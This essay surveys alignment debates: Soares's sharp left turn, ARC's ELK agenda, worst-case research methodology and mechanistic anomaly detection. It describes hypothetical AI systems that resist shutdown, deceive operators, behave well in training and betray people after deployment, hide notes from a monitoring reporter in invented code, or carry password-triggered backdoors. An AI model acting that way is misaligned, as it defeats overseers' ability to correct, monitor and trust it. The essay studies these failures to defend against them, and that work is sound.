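Soares expects an AI at some point to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats. He predicts that its abilities will then carry over to situations far from anything in its training, but that its alignment won't. He calls this the sharp left turn, and thinks every workable plan for alignment will probably have to deal with it.

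His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more copies of their genes, and hunger and sexual desire drove them to do so. The apes had no concept of genetic fitness, and when humans later came to understand it, they didn't adopt it as their aim. They invented condoms and went on enjoying good food. Similarly, an AI might behave well in training because of habits it drops once it understands more.

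Soares also explains why abilities might carry over better than goals. Many tasks reward accurate beliefs and good planning, so almost any training pushes an AI towards them. No similar pressure pushes an AI towards its developers' goals, because good planning helps with nearly any goal. Better planning may even undo some of the training, because a good planner is more likely to notice that it can't achieve much once it is switched off, and to resist being switched off.

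He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many video games and simulations. The AI pursues objectives that people describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, avoids stripping a Minecraft world of its resources and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI still avoids the wishful thinking that training corrected, because accurate beliefs are useful to it. But it no longer accepts being removed, and it deceives its operators when that helps it avoid being shut down.

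This doesn't require an AI to redesign itself. Humans can't rewrite their own brains, yet they outperform other animals by a wide margin. Soares also thinks alignment is about as hard as mastering other scientific fields. He is pessimistic because so few people are working on what he considers the central problem.

The evidence for a sharp left turn is thin. Human evolution is a single case, and natural selection couldn't anticipate what humans would do or adjust its methods to prevent it. Soares accepts that developers have a better chance because they can do both, although he doesn't think current proposals take enough advantage of this. He also says that an AI's good answers to moral questions are little evidence of whether he is right, and that sceptics will probably remain sceptical until it is too late. That makes his prediction hard to test, but he says a better technical understanding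 of intelligence could change his mind. So could an AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify those levels in advance.

### Abilities gained outside training

In a second post, Soares asked whether various research plans addressed the sharp left turn. He wrote the part about ELK as a dialogue with an imaginary Greenblatt, and warned that he had probably misunderstood the plans in important ways. The imaginary Greenblatt argues that if gradient descent can create an intelligent system, a similar process should be able to decode it.

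Soares replies that the new abilities may not come from gradient descent. Humans became far more capable through culture and textbooks, while their genes changed little. If an AI improves similarly, developers may not be able to correct its new misbehaviour quickly through training.

A commenter gave the example of a language model with fixed parameters, connected to a data store and given some simple goals. The model writes down ideas, tests them, records what works, and uses the results to write better instructions for itself. The system could become much more capable without further training. A reporter whose parameters were also fixed would still be built for the system as it was at the start, and might not understand the notes at all if the model wrote them in a code it had invented.

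In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano said that he often thinks about abilities that arise outside ordinary training, and that he knows of no case that ruins ARC's approach. For example, an AI might search internally for good hypotheses or policies. ARC would then need training that rewards the AI for aligning its own search, and an aligned search would have to be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. Christiano tentatively expected ARC's methods to provide the reward if they worked at all. He had no definite way to make an aligned search easy enough to learn, but saw no reason in principle why this should be hard.

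Something like natural selection might also occur inside the AI. Some patterns of thought could dominate because they are good at gaining influence, even if the AI never predicted that they would be useful. Christiano thinks this could be harder to deal with, because the AI has less control over the process. Having the AI run a deliberate search that outperforms the selection might help, but he says this would be difficult.

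If the AI instead improves its own methods of thinking, Christiano relies on it already being aligned. An aligned AI would want to remain aligned, so it would try to address the risks of new methods. It might fail, just as people might fail to align the AI systems they build. He considers this a real problem but not an objection specific to ARC's plan, since people would face much the same risk if they discovered the new methods themselves.

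Christiano's reply is reasonable if the earlier steps of his plan have reliably aligned the AI before it begins to improve itself. Soares argues that they probably won't have. He expects training to produce good behaviour that looks reliable but fails when the AI's abilities grow, so an AI that seems to want to remain aligned may not help at that point.

### Concepts the reporter can't follow

Soares next objects that the AI's concepts may become unreadable to the reporter just as the AI becomes dangerous. He compares the reporter to a scientist scanning the brains of mammals as they evolve. The scientist works out how the visual cortex represents what an animal sees, and can still follow what the brains are doing as the animals become primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scanner doesn't help the scientist understand its thoughts about topology.

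Christiano replies that ARC wants to keep the reporter up to date as training changes the AI. He usually considers a single step of gradient descent and asks how developers with a good reporter before the step could find a good one after it. If they can always do so, the reporter will keep up through any number of steps, as in a proof by induction. This answers the brain-scanning analogy well if the new concepts come from gradient descent, even when they appear quickly. It doesn't help if the AI invents them between training steps, like the language model with its notes, but that is again the problem of an AI gaining abilities outside training.

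Christiano suspects that Soares is only saying that ELK might be unsolvable. If so, the objection supports part of ARC's case. Failing to match an AI's new concepts to human ones is a failure of ontology identification, the problem ARC put at the core of ELK. Someone who expects the concepts to become too strange for any reporter to translate believes that ontology identification is very hard, which is a reason to think that ELK contains much of the difficulty of alignment.

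Soares praises John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that many different minds will arrive at similar concepts because those concepts reflect how the world is organised. If the work succeeded, people might be able to identify an AI's concepts even after the AI had changed how it understands the world. Soares doubts it will succeed, but considers it an attempt to solve the real problem. By contrast, he lists ELK among nine or more approaches that either assume the problem away or hope to avoid it.

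Yet both projects try to connect an AI's concepts to human ones. Soares treats them differently because he thinks ELK assumes slow, steady progress through gradient descent. Greenblatt's plan openly makes that assumption, but the criticism is less fair to ARC's larger aim of finding a worst-case solution, because a method that worked however training shaped an AI would have to cope with very strange concepts. Even with such a method, Soares would regard identifying the concepts as only the first step, since developers would still have to make the AI pursue the one they chose.

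### A reporter that needs aligning

Soares thinks a reporter that does keep up with a rapidly improving AI will be able to understand an alien mind, and may need abilities that humanity will first get from AI systems that have already made the sharp left turn. Developers would then have to keep the reporter honest through its own sharp left turn.

He thinks this would be at least as hard as building an AI that reliably fills the universe with diamonds, because a diamond is carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, while truthfulness depends on what the AI communicates, what its operators believe and which translations of unfamiliar concepts would mislead them. So if developers could keep a powerful reporter truthful, they would already know how to direct a powerful AI towards a goal of their choice.

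The sceptical forum post that asked how trusting a reporter differs from trusting the whole AI gives a shorter version of this argument. It adds that a sufficiently smart AI can do whatever it likes, however clever the constraints. One reader replied that the causal diagrams in ARC's report only serve to make the idea concrete, and that much of the report's length comes from explaining why simple methods fail. The reader also thought that ELK matters because it tries to overcome the limits of methods like debate and sets an upper bound on how powerful interpretability could be. This reply is a good defence of ELK as a research topic, but it doesn't explain why anyone could trust the reporter.

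In his answer to Soares, Christiano objects to treating the reporter as a separate AI trying to decode the predictor from outside. In the SmartVault example, the reporter is an extra output that reuses the predictor's calculations. It is a little like an interpreter at a physics lecture, who has to follow what the physicist says but doesn't have to make the discoveries. A reporter of this kind might be much simpler than the predictor and have no goals of its own. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably the typical case.

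But the reporter has to understand how the predictor represents things. If the predictor keeps training new internal models that each represent things differently, the reporter has to keep learning new representations. It then becomes a learning system whose own training could go wrong, as happens with the meta-human-simulator. So Soares's argument is weak against a simple reporter for a stable predictor, but stronger against the kind of reporter a self-improving AI would require.

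### The conditional statement

Soares tried to find a statement that everyone could accept despite these disagreements. In Soares's notes on Greenblatt's plan, he proposed that plans of Christiano's type offer little hope if certain things are true. The proposal mixes "and" with "or", but on the most natural reading any one of these conditions would be enough:

- Gradient descent on a robust objective can't quickly and easily bring the goals of early AGIs close enough to the intended ones.
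- People have to use early AGIs in high-stakes situations unlike their training in order to survive, and the AGIs can recognise those situations. They might do so because adversarial training can't disguise the difference, or because the crucial decisions are obvious in themselves, such as a decision that would give the AI control of everything.
- Early AGIs can become much more capable in unfamiliar situations by means other than further gradient descent.

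An optimist could accept this statement and still say that all three conditions are false. But the optimist would have to be right about all three, because the plan fails if even one is true. If each condition independently had a 30% chance of being true, the chance that at least one was true would be about 66% (1 − 0.7³). The 30% figure is made up, and the conditions probably aren't independent, since all of them depend on how AI behaves outside its training.

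According to Soares, Greenblatt tentatively accepted the statement and Christiano did not. In a comment beneath the notes, someone who appears to be Greenblatt accepts only a weaker version, that this specific plan is much less likely to work if the conditions are true. Even if confident that they were true, the commenter would still consider work on parts of the plan a good bet. Whether ELK is sufficient is therefore a separate question from whether it deserves priority, since someone who thinks the complete plan will probably fail can still think its parts are worth studying, perhaps because a better plan could use them.

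Soares also thinks two parts of the problem are the wrong ones to work on: stopping an AGI from realising that people have deployed it, and building a reporter that can withstand a superintelligent adversary. He agrees that both are very difficult, and this is part of his objection, but he expects researchers to solve toy versions of them.

### Whether to begin with concrete failures

Christiano's strongest complaint is about method. He wants researchers to find the hardest difficulty they can describe concretely, try to solve it, and learn from the attempt. ARC does this by imagining specific ways an AI's abilities might extend far beyond its training. The AI might have a causal model of the world that stays accurate in new places, make long chains of valid deductions, or keep learning by trial and error after deployment. For each case, ARC asks whether the reporter would keep working too.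 Christiano says he hasn't found a fatal problem this way. He finds the sharp left turn too vague to analyse, because Soares doesn't describe what the AI would be computing or why a reporter would fail to follow it.

One could answer that the danger lies in kinds of thinking that nobody can describe. Christiano anticipates this and suggests two tests. Researchers could take a fact about good reasoning that people struggled to discover, and ask whether an alignment method would have worked on an AI that used it before anyone understood why it helped. They could also suppose that an AI relies on some unknown fact about mathematics or causation. These tests don't cover everything, but they show that people can study methods of thinking they don't understand.

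In the same discussion, Wentworth objected that Christiano was assuming that stating the problem faithfully and concretely isn't the hard part. If it is, a researcher who works only on problems that are already clear will probably never reach the important one. Wentworth recommended looking at the failures of many different approaches and trying to define what they seem to have in common. Until someone has defined it, he would mostly ignore plans that don't seem to address it. He compared waiting for a precise account before changing one's mind to claiming to have no idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until the final clinical trial is over. He also thought Christiano's method would systematically overlook dangers nobody had thought of.

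Christiano replied that by "concrete" he means having examples of a difficulty and of particular methods that fail because of it, not mathematical formality. Researchers can already tell concrete stories about deceptive alignment, about AI concepts that don't match human ones, and about people being too easy to fool for debate to work. He thinks working on these examples is a good way to find any deeper problem behind the failures. But he knew of no alignment method that had overcome all of its concrete difficulties and then failed because of a sharp left turn, so he didn't think anyone had derived the idea of a sharp left turn from a pattern of failures.

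He compared the situation to cryptography, where an engineer might propose a better way of distributing keys to stop an attacker from secretly intercepting and altering messages between two people. The engineer should fix this known weakness even if a sceptic is right that security is hard and that the real danger is unknown.

Someone, probably Wentworth since Christiano was responding to him, answered this reply with "I basically buy it". But elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth maintained that Christiano was ignoring a whole class of useful evidence. Another participant suggested that Christiano was asking for concrete problems while Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky were asking for concrete solutions. Christiano disagreed, saying that ARC was writing actual algorithms intended to solve major difficulties, and that Soares and Yudkowsky were vague about both problems and solutions.

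Christiano is right that researchers can't improve a plan much unless critics explain how it fails. But the lack of examples in 2022 is only weak evidence against the sharp left turn, because Soares was describing something that would happen to AI more capable than any that existed then. The language model that improves itself through its notes is also a fairly concrete example of a reporter failing to keep up with its model. Researchers can test a method on this example, though it doesn't show that such a system would become dangerous.

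### Wentworth's later position

Wentworth's approach changed little afterwards. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he says he looks for "robust bottlenecks", meaning problems that come up on many paths to alignment. He had spent the past few years mainly on natural abstraction, studying which features of an environment many different learning systems would come to use as concepts, how trained systems would represent them, and how people could detect them.

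Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. His best guess is that Yudkowsky expects AI systems to use concepts fundamentally alien to human ones, at least where it matters. He says that if he changed his mind about this one question, most of his other views would look like Yudkowsky's.

This makes ontology identification a large part of a disagreement that predates ELK. If an AI's concepts are close to human ones, a direct translator could be fairly simple, and it might also be easier to give the AI a goal people understand. If the concepts are alien, both tasks become much harder. Wentworth would rather study how concepts form than design ways to train a reporter, so his view supports ARC's choice of problem more than its choice of method.

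## Whether a solution has to work in the worst case

ARC's method is a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker looks for a counterexample. One researcher can play both roles. Christiano and colleagues let the breaker set the counterexample in any logically consistent and physically possible world, however unlikely, and a single counterexample is enough to reject the proposal.

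ELK's share of the difficulty of alignment therefore depends partly on whether this is the right standard.

### How the game works

The breaker has to describe how the predictor works and how people would label the training cases, in enough detail to show which bad reporter training could produce. ARC asks only for narrow elicitation, so borderline answers don't count. The breaker can also win by showing that a method takes too much computation. ARC wants a method that needs only a little more computation than training the same AI without it, because otherwise developers who skip it will get ahead.

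The builder can respond by asking for more detail until the breaker's story contradicts itself. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes this happening to one of his own stories. He had imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms, which would defeat imitative generalisation because the AI would never need to connect atoms to anything people care about. The story contradicts itself because the AI's own computer is part of the world, and it can't run a detailed simulation that includes itself. But the same problem would return if the AI used a coarser model that people still found alien.

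Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked how Christiano decides when a failure story is convincing enough to drop a method. Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". In the same discussion, a commenter offered a loose story that seemed to meet this test, and complained that Christiano must be using an unstated standard for which stories count. The complaint has some force, because two careful people could disagree about whether a given story rules out a method. Christiano and his co-authors answer that they can always make a vague step more precise if someone challenges it, as mathematicians can with an informal proof.

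### One round of the game

A predictor might first compute that a robber enters the vault, then that he takes the diamond, and only at the end what the camera will show. The builder in Christiano and colleagues' example uses this order to favour the direct translator. The reporter may read any of the predictor's intermediate results, but the builder penalises it for all the computation needed to produce them, and for its own computation. If its own computation were not penalised, the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest of the work itself.

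Suppose the robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, steals the diamond and leaves, and the screen rips much later. For illustration, suppose the predictor needs 100 steps, and infers the theft at step 60 and the rip at step 95. The direct translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" at step 60. The human simulator has to wait until step 95, because a person watching the video would suspect nothing until the screen ripped. Both answers are correct, so only the penalty distinguishes the two reporters, and it favors the direct translator.

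The breaker points out that a reporter under this penalty gains by answering as early as possible. It could say "yes, the diamond is safe" as soon as it finds proof either that the diamond will be in the room or that a person will believe it is. People's beliefs are correct in all the training cases, so both kinds of proof lead to the right answer there, and the second may sometimes be available sooner. If each further step of an enormous predictor takes a lot of computation, even an occasional saving justifies a lot of searching for such proofs.

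A more careful robber will steal the diamond only if he can do it undetected. At step 20 he tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever find out. The predictor hasn't yet worked out whether he will steal the diamond, but it is already certain that no person will believe the diamond is gone. The reporter therefore stops at step 20 and says the diamond is safe, even though the robber takes it at step 60.

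That ends the round. Nobody has to estimate how often such robbers turn up, or how likely training is to find the shortcut.

ARC's researchers still learned from this failure that the bad reporter must contain something like a direct translator, because it looks for proof that the diamond is really there as well as proof about people's beliefs. If developers knew the shortcut in advance, they could search for the translator that scores best when combined with it, then discard the shortcut. But they usually won't know it, because the best shortcuts depend on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues hope that imitative generalisation could find the shortcuts in a form people can recognise and remove.

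### Why ARC chose such a strict rule

ARC's main worry is running out of time. A method that works on AI at about the human level may fail soon after AI passes that level, particularly if the method relies on people being hard to outsmart. Today's models may be too weak to show the failure, and by the time experiments become easy, people may urgently need the answer. Researchers can study the problem on paper before stronger models exist.

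The strict rule may also make the research easier. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often simpler than finding out how it behaves in practice, and a method that has to work everywhere must work in toy cases that fit on a whiteboard. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* also says that the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one. The rule narrows the search too. If a proposal depends on neural networks happening to store facts in a convenient place, the researcher can drop it without finding out whether they do.

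Christiano is also optimistic because researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. He would regard a clear account of why alignment is impossible in some simple case as a good consolation prize. But he bases his estimate of roughly even odds of success on "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and says feasibility is one of his biggest concerns about the method.

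Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thinks people often confuse several different reasons for assuming the worst. He wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) just after noticing that he had confused two of them himself.

One reason to worry about the worst case is that an opponent is working against you. If ten people check a misaligned AI's actions for hidden dangers, they can't rely on disastrous actions being a tiny fraction of the possible ones, because the AI will look for those. A different reason is that most of the available options are bad. Gradient descent may produce a dangerous model because dangerous models are common, but it doesn't select for danger. If half the models it might find were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one. The risk therefore depends on how common dangerous models are, and the existence of one is little evidence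 that the risk is high.

In ELK, the planner searches for plans that people will rate highly, so if the reporter wrongly describes a disastrous plan as safe, the planner may well find it. That justifies assuming the worst about plans. Training has no similar tendency to select predictors that defeat the reporter, so such a predictor is a practical danger only to the extent that training is likely to produce it. Yet ARC's rule is to assume the worst about predictors too.

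Shlegeris's comparison with cryptography gives the best defence of this second assumption. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening. A method that works under that assumption also works in every milder case. This is a good reason to choose a hard version of a problem, but it doesn't show how often the hard version occurs. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with distinguishing when to believe that things will go badly from when to concentrate on cases where they do. ARC's rule is about what to concentrate on, so a counterexample isn't evidence that ELK will be hard in practice.

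Another of Shlegeris's reasons involves some simple mathematics. Suppose the chance of success P follows a logistic curve,

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where x is the progress researchers have made minus the progress the problem requires. A small amount of extra progress then raises P at a rate of P(1 − P). That is 0.25 when P is 50%, and about 0.01 when P is either 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good when the outcome is evenly balanced. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore prepare for worlds that are worse than expected, and a pessimist should do the opposite. Neither of them gets a reason to prepare for the very worst world. If ELK is almost hopeless there, the work pays off only if it also helps in easier ones.

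### Ranking proposals by how much they help

The contestant who reviewed ARC's report on LessWrong was not convinced by its reasons for requiring a solution to work in the worst case. The reviewer thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and wanted ARC to give estimates such as "this method makes the direct translator about 2% more likely." The reviewer also asked what ELK would look like in cases of medium difficulty, and what ARC would do if it expected human-level AI within two years and still had no solution.

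ARC's rule does discard information that a developer would want. If one method fails on 1 in every 1,000 predictors that training might produce, and another fails on 999 in every 1,000, both count as failures under the rule. A company that had to use one of them next month would care a great deal about the difference.

But nobody had a sound way to arrive at a figure like 2%. In the discussion under the report, a co-author admitted that the game isn't well suited to estimating how likely each method is to help. If a solution didn't have to work in the worst case, this co-author would prefer much messier reasoning built around early experiments. So the reviewer was asking for a different kind of research, and ARC couldn't have met the request by explaining its existing work better.

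*Success without dignity*, an essay on how people might get through the arrival of very powerful AI, is closer to what the reviewer wanted. Its author describes measures that "could work", but admits that readers will easily think of ways they could fail. A breaker would reject all of them, but a reader can still ask whether they would improve the odds.

Christiano and colleagues say that many machine learning researchers doubt theoretical work on alignment in general, because it gets too little feedback and is only loosely connected to the risks. They share many of these concerns, but believe the game provides enough feedback because a proposal either survives or fails. That feedback still depends on people's judgement of which stories are plausible, as Shah's question showed.

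In *My research methodology*, Christiano expects applied work eventually to take orders of magnitude more effort than theory, even if theorists find a very good algorithm. Researchers would still need experiments to measure how much the algorithm adds to the cost of training, and those experiments might reveal failures nobody had imagined. He wants people to do both kinds of work at once, partly because theory may well produce no large insight.

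Leopold Aschenbrenner was blunter in a 2023 survey of alignment research. He counted ELK among Christiano's useful contributions, but described ARC's next project, on "heuristic arguments", as roughly "trying to solve alignment via galaxy-brained math proofs". He argued that almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, intuition and crude tricks, and he expected the same of alignment. He was about as critical of the AI companies' plan to extend human feedback step by step, which he saw as improvising and hoping for the best. He wanted researchers to think hard about which methods might work on superhuman AI and then test them on existing models.

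The history Aschenbrenner appeals to is mostly about making AI more capable, where a failed idea shows up as a bad score. A human simulator gets a perfect score, so trial and error guided by that score would never expose it. Researchers can avoid this problem by building cases where they know the truth and the labels don't reflect it. Aschenbrenner's approach is sensible wherever they can do so, and they can use the breaker's stories for ideas about which cases to build.

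### Whether imperfect methods add up

In an appendix to ARC's report, Christiano and colleagues describe what they would do if someone handed them a powerful AI with very little time to prepare. They would train many reporters, using different penalties and training data, and treat a plan as dangerous if even one reporter said that it involved tampering. A reporter that fails will probably do so by saying what a person would believe. They therefore think people should listen to a reporter that raises an alarm no person would have raised, even if all the others disagree.

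A reader of an early draft asked why ARC expected several methods to be better than one. The reader imagined a predictor whose concepts are so unfamiliar that predicting "the human says the diamond is still there" is easier than translating those concepts into human ones. Penalties on complexity, computation time and the use of late results might then all make matters worse by pushing training towards the human simulator.

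One author replied that the benefit comes mostly from keeping the reporters separate. If developers train one reporter with several penalties, a harmful penalty can cancel out a useful one. With separate reporters, a harmful penalty spoils only the reporter it was used on, and a single honest reporter is enough to alert developers to a problem. Reporters may also need little compute compared with the predictor, so developers could train many of them. The author conceded that the reader might be right about complexity, and to a lesser extent about computation time, but couldn't easily see how a reporter that translates the predictor's concepts would ever depend on later results than one that predicts the video and then interprets it as a person would.

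The extra reporters help less if they fail for the same reason. Suppose developers use three methods, each with a 30% chance of producing a human simulator. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If every failure has the same cause, the three methods always fail together, and the chance is still 30%.

The methods' failures could also be partly correlated. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the predictor's concepts are too alien for any of the methods to work, and that otherwise each method fails independently 12.5% of the time. Each method still fails 30% of the time overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). All three fail together about 20.2% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³), and adding more methods of the same kind cannot bring this below 20%.

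The human simulator is a likely common cause of failure because training favors it whichever penalty developers choose. People's labels reward it under every method, and the model it needs of how people think stays the same size however large the predictor becomes. The direct translator has to interpret the predictor itself, so its task gets harder as the predictor grows more complicated or more alien.

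ARC's report contains an example, set in the Game of Life, that could defeat three penalties at once. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. People in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or drift. The predictor simulates the individual cells.

- A penalty on complexity fails if the objects are large enough. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, while the simulator needs only people's rough rules for how objects behave.
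- A penalty on computation time fails for a similar reason, since the translator has to check every cell in the pattern.
- A third penalty falls on reporters that work with many different predictors. It is meant to catch the simulator, which can work with any predictor that outputs a video, while a translator fits only one. But a simulator can memorise what its own predictor looks like and talk nonsense when connected to any other. Three simple rules are easy to memorise.

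Developers who trained one reporter with each penalty could end up with three human simulators. All three would call the same tampered vault safe, so the developers would see no disagreement that could reveal the problem. Christiano and colleagues would try to avoid this by using labellers who make different mistakes and training some reporters on cases the predictor has never seen. These measures make the reporters less alike, but every reporter still learns from what people can work out.

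The planner makes matters worse. Suppose that, instead of working or failing completely, each reporter is mostly honest but misses 30% of tampering plans, independently of the others. Three reporters together would miss only 2.7% of such plans. But if the planner considers 100 of them, the chance that at least one gets past all three is about 94% (1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰), and a plan that fakes a perfect outcome is likely to get a very high rating. This is Shlegeris's case of an opponent, where a low average failure rate offers little protection.

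Adding reporters also adds false alarms. If each one objects to 5% of safe plans, independently of the others, three reporters will block about 14% of safe plans and twenty will block about 64%. ARC's researchers warn that their argument for heeding an alarm from a single reporter fails if developers train any reporter to say frightening things, or to differ from the others just for variety.

They thought these methods together might plausibly work for ordinary mismatches between an AI's concepts and human ones, but would almost certainly fail for large models that learn and plan internally.

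### Which claims need the strict rule

The argument that eliciting latent knowledge is necessary for alignment doesn't depend on having a worst-case solution, because people have to address or avoid the risk of unreported knowledge whether or not any method could work on every conceivable predictor.

Whether eliciting latent knowledge is sufficient depends much more on having a worst-case solution, because ARC's researchers claimed sufficiency only for that kind of solution. With a method that usually works, raters would usually have the information they need, but the planner would search for the exceptions. Someone could still call such a method sufficient for an AI that considers few plans, or whose plans people can partly check themselves.

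The difficulty claim is the most sensitive to the choice of standard. In the earlier illustration, ELK's 88% share came from a 0.2 chance of solving ELK and a 0.8 chance of solving the rest of alignment. A person might well choose the first figure with the worst case in mind and the second with ordinary practice in mind. If the rest of alignment also had to work in the worst case, its chance might be only 0.2 too, and ELK's share would drop to 50%. ARC looked for hard cases in every step of its own plan, so it compared those steps by one standard. Its result doesn't carry over to people who judge ELK by its most difficult cases and everything else by what will probably happen.

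Part of the case for making ELK a priority holds even if no worst-case solution exists. Christiano and colleagues argue that their work would still help experimenters know which failures to look for and give them methods to try if the current ones stop working. It can also help researchers judge how far to trust debate and similar techniques. If people eventually hand alignment research over to AI systems, having done some of it themselves will help them supervise it.

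In the discussion under the report, the author who answered the question about combining methods made the more modest claim that the work would mostly help by suggesting algorithms and difficulties, as one input to a messier process that relies on experiments. Work used this way doesn't have to produce a worst-case solution, but the breaker's stories must somewhat resemble what goes wrong in real systems. The story of the careful robber is useful to an experimenter if trained reporters really do learn the shortcut of saying what people will believe, and playing the game can't show whether they do.

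## What the Alignment Research Center found when it pursued a worst-case solution

In 2021, Christiano thought ARC's theoretical approach had roughly even odds of success. When he returned as executive director in 2026, he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that ARC had about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. The two estimates measure different things, because the later one counts only what ARC can achieve before AI makes its researchers unnecessary, and it requires methods that work on networks trained on real-world data. But ARC had spent much of the intervening time looking for a worst-case solution to ELK, and it still didn't have one.

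### Asking why the diamond appears

Most of the methods in ARC's 2021 report train a reporter and try to penalise the bad ones. ARC's favourite candidate was to examine the reasons why the predictor's outputs are consistent with one another, and during 2022 ARC moved almost entirely to this approach. Christiano described it that November in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In the SmartVault, mechanistic anomaly detection would work like this:

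1. People collect many cases in which they are confident that nobody tampered with anything. The diamond stayed in the vault, and the predictor forecast footage of a diamond.
2. An algorithm looks inside the predictor for an explanation of these forecasts. There is a lot to explain, because the diamond fills a complicated pattern of pixels, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it looks the same from one moment to the next. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation may be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays put.
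3. The planner proposes a new plan, and the predictor again forecasts footage of a diamond. The algorithm checks whether the same explanation accounts for this forecast.
4. If it doesn't, people treat the plan as dangerous.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the footage doesn't change, but the usual explanation for it no longer applies, because the atoms didn't stay in place. The picture looks the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the test. A diamond's atoms normally keep their arrangement because small disturbances can't move them, but here a very large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

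A real predictor may have many reasons to forecast a diamond, and people can't be sure that their trusted cases are free of tampering. Christiano therefore assumes only that tampering accounts for less than a small share, ε, of the forecasts. The algorithm splits the explanation into separate reasons and considers every set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases. A new plan passes only if every such set explains why the diamond appears.

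Suppose ε is 0.2%, and the diamond appears in 99.8% of the trusted cases because nothing disturbed it, in 0.1% because a guard knocked it over and put it back, and in 0.1% because of tampering that nobody noticed. The algorithm passes plans that leave the diamond undisturbed, since no set of reasons can cover enough cases without that one. But that reason covers enough cases by itself, so the algorithm flags any plan whose good footage depends on tampering, as well as the plan where the guard knocks the diamond over and puts it back. Christiano considers such false alarms manageable.

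### What people gain and lose without a reporter

This method does not train a model to match people's answers, so training cannot favor a human simulator over a direct translator.

The method might also catch deceptive alignment. Christiano imagines a video predictor whose goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. In training it forecasts accurately because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. After deployment it gives false forecasts to help a robot rebellion. It uses the same knowledge of the world both times, but its forecasts vary with its beliefs in training and with its strategy after deployment. If an algorithm can tell these two mechanisms apart, developers can shut the predictor down and retrain it. That won't be enough if shutting it down would cause a catastrophe, or if people can't supervise the case even after the algorithm flags it.

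In exchange, people lose the ability to ask questions. An alarm means that the diamond appears on camera for a new reason, which could be a theft or an ingenious defence. If nobody attempted a robbery in any of the trusted cases, then the first time the AI stops a robber, the diamond will appear for a reason absent from those cases. The algorithm may then raise an alarm, as it would for tampering, even though the owner bought the system to deal with robbers.

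Christiano's proposed remedy uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted cases, both sensors' readings have a shared cause, the diamond being safe. The same is true when a clever defence succeeds, but not when a robber fools both the camera and the plate. The algorithm could look for this shared cause instead of requiring the whole chain of causes to be familiar. Whether that is possible depends on how the explanations work, so ARC mostly put the idea aside until it knew.

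David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, expects false alarms to be common. He thinks a robber with a slightly different drill might set one off, while his former colleagues think it would take something more outlandish. He also doubts that betrayal by a deceptive AI would count as unusual. Such an AI always does whatever helps it gain power, so it could behave well in training and turn on people later for the same reason. A narrower definition of "the same reason" would catch the betrayal but produce more false alarms. Nobody can settle this yet, because no one has written the algorithm.

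In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested simpler detectors on language models and found none that worked across all their models and tasks.

### What counts as an explanation

ARC's method requires a definition of "explanation" that an algorithm can use. ARC wants what it calls heuristic explanations, which are mathematical arguments that an algorithm can find and apply, and that a better argument can overturn. It doesn't require proofs, because nobody expects to prove that a complex predictor will keep a diamond in place from one moment to the next. It also can't rely on explanations written for people, because a large network may work in ways no person could follow.

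ARC set out this problem in a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. The presumption is that two things are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near a million, about 1 whole number in 13.8 is prime. If N and N + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime for about 1 in 191 values of N. But N + 2 is odd whenever N is, and correcting for this and for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on raises the estimate to about 1 in 145. The chance falls as numbers get larger, but slowly enough that the pairs should never run out. Nobody has proved this, but most mathematicians find the argument convincing.

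An algorithm that searches for explanations also needs a way to score them. ARC's candidate is surprise accounting, which adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once you have the explanation. For example, suppose a network answers "yes" to 20 questions, and a naive guess gives each "yes" a 50% chance, for a total of 20 bits of surprise. An explanation that takes 5 bits to specify and makes all the answers certain lowers the total to 5. One that just lists the 20 answers leaves the total at 20. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), Jacob Hilton of ARC called surprise accounting an informal framework with many missing details.

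### ELK as one of two problems

By the time of Hilton's October 2024 overview, ARC was dividing most of its work between two "central subproblems", ELK and alignment robustness. Alignment robustness means that an AI keeps trying to do what its operators want in situations unlike its training. Deceptive alignment is the standard example of a failure of this robustness.

ARC hoped to use heuristic explanations to detect anomalies for ELK and, for robustness, mainly to estimate the probability of rare behaviour, including behaviour nobody can trigger in a test. Suppose a model will do something terrible if its input contains a password that nobody can find. Testers could try inputs for years and see nothing wrong, but an algorithm that analysed the password check could still estimate how often a random input would pass it.

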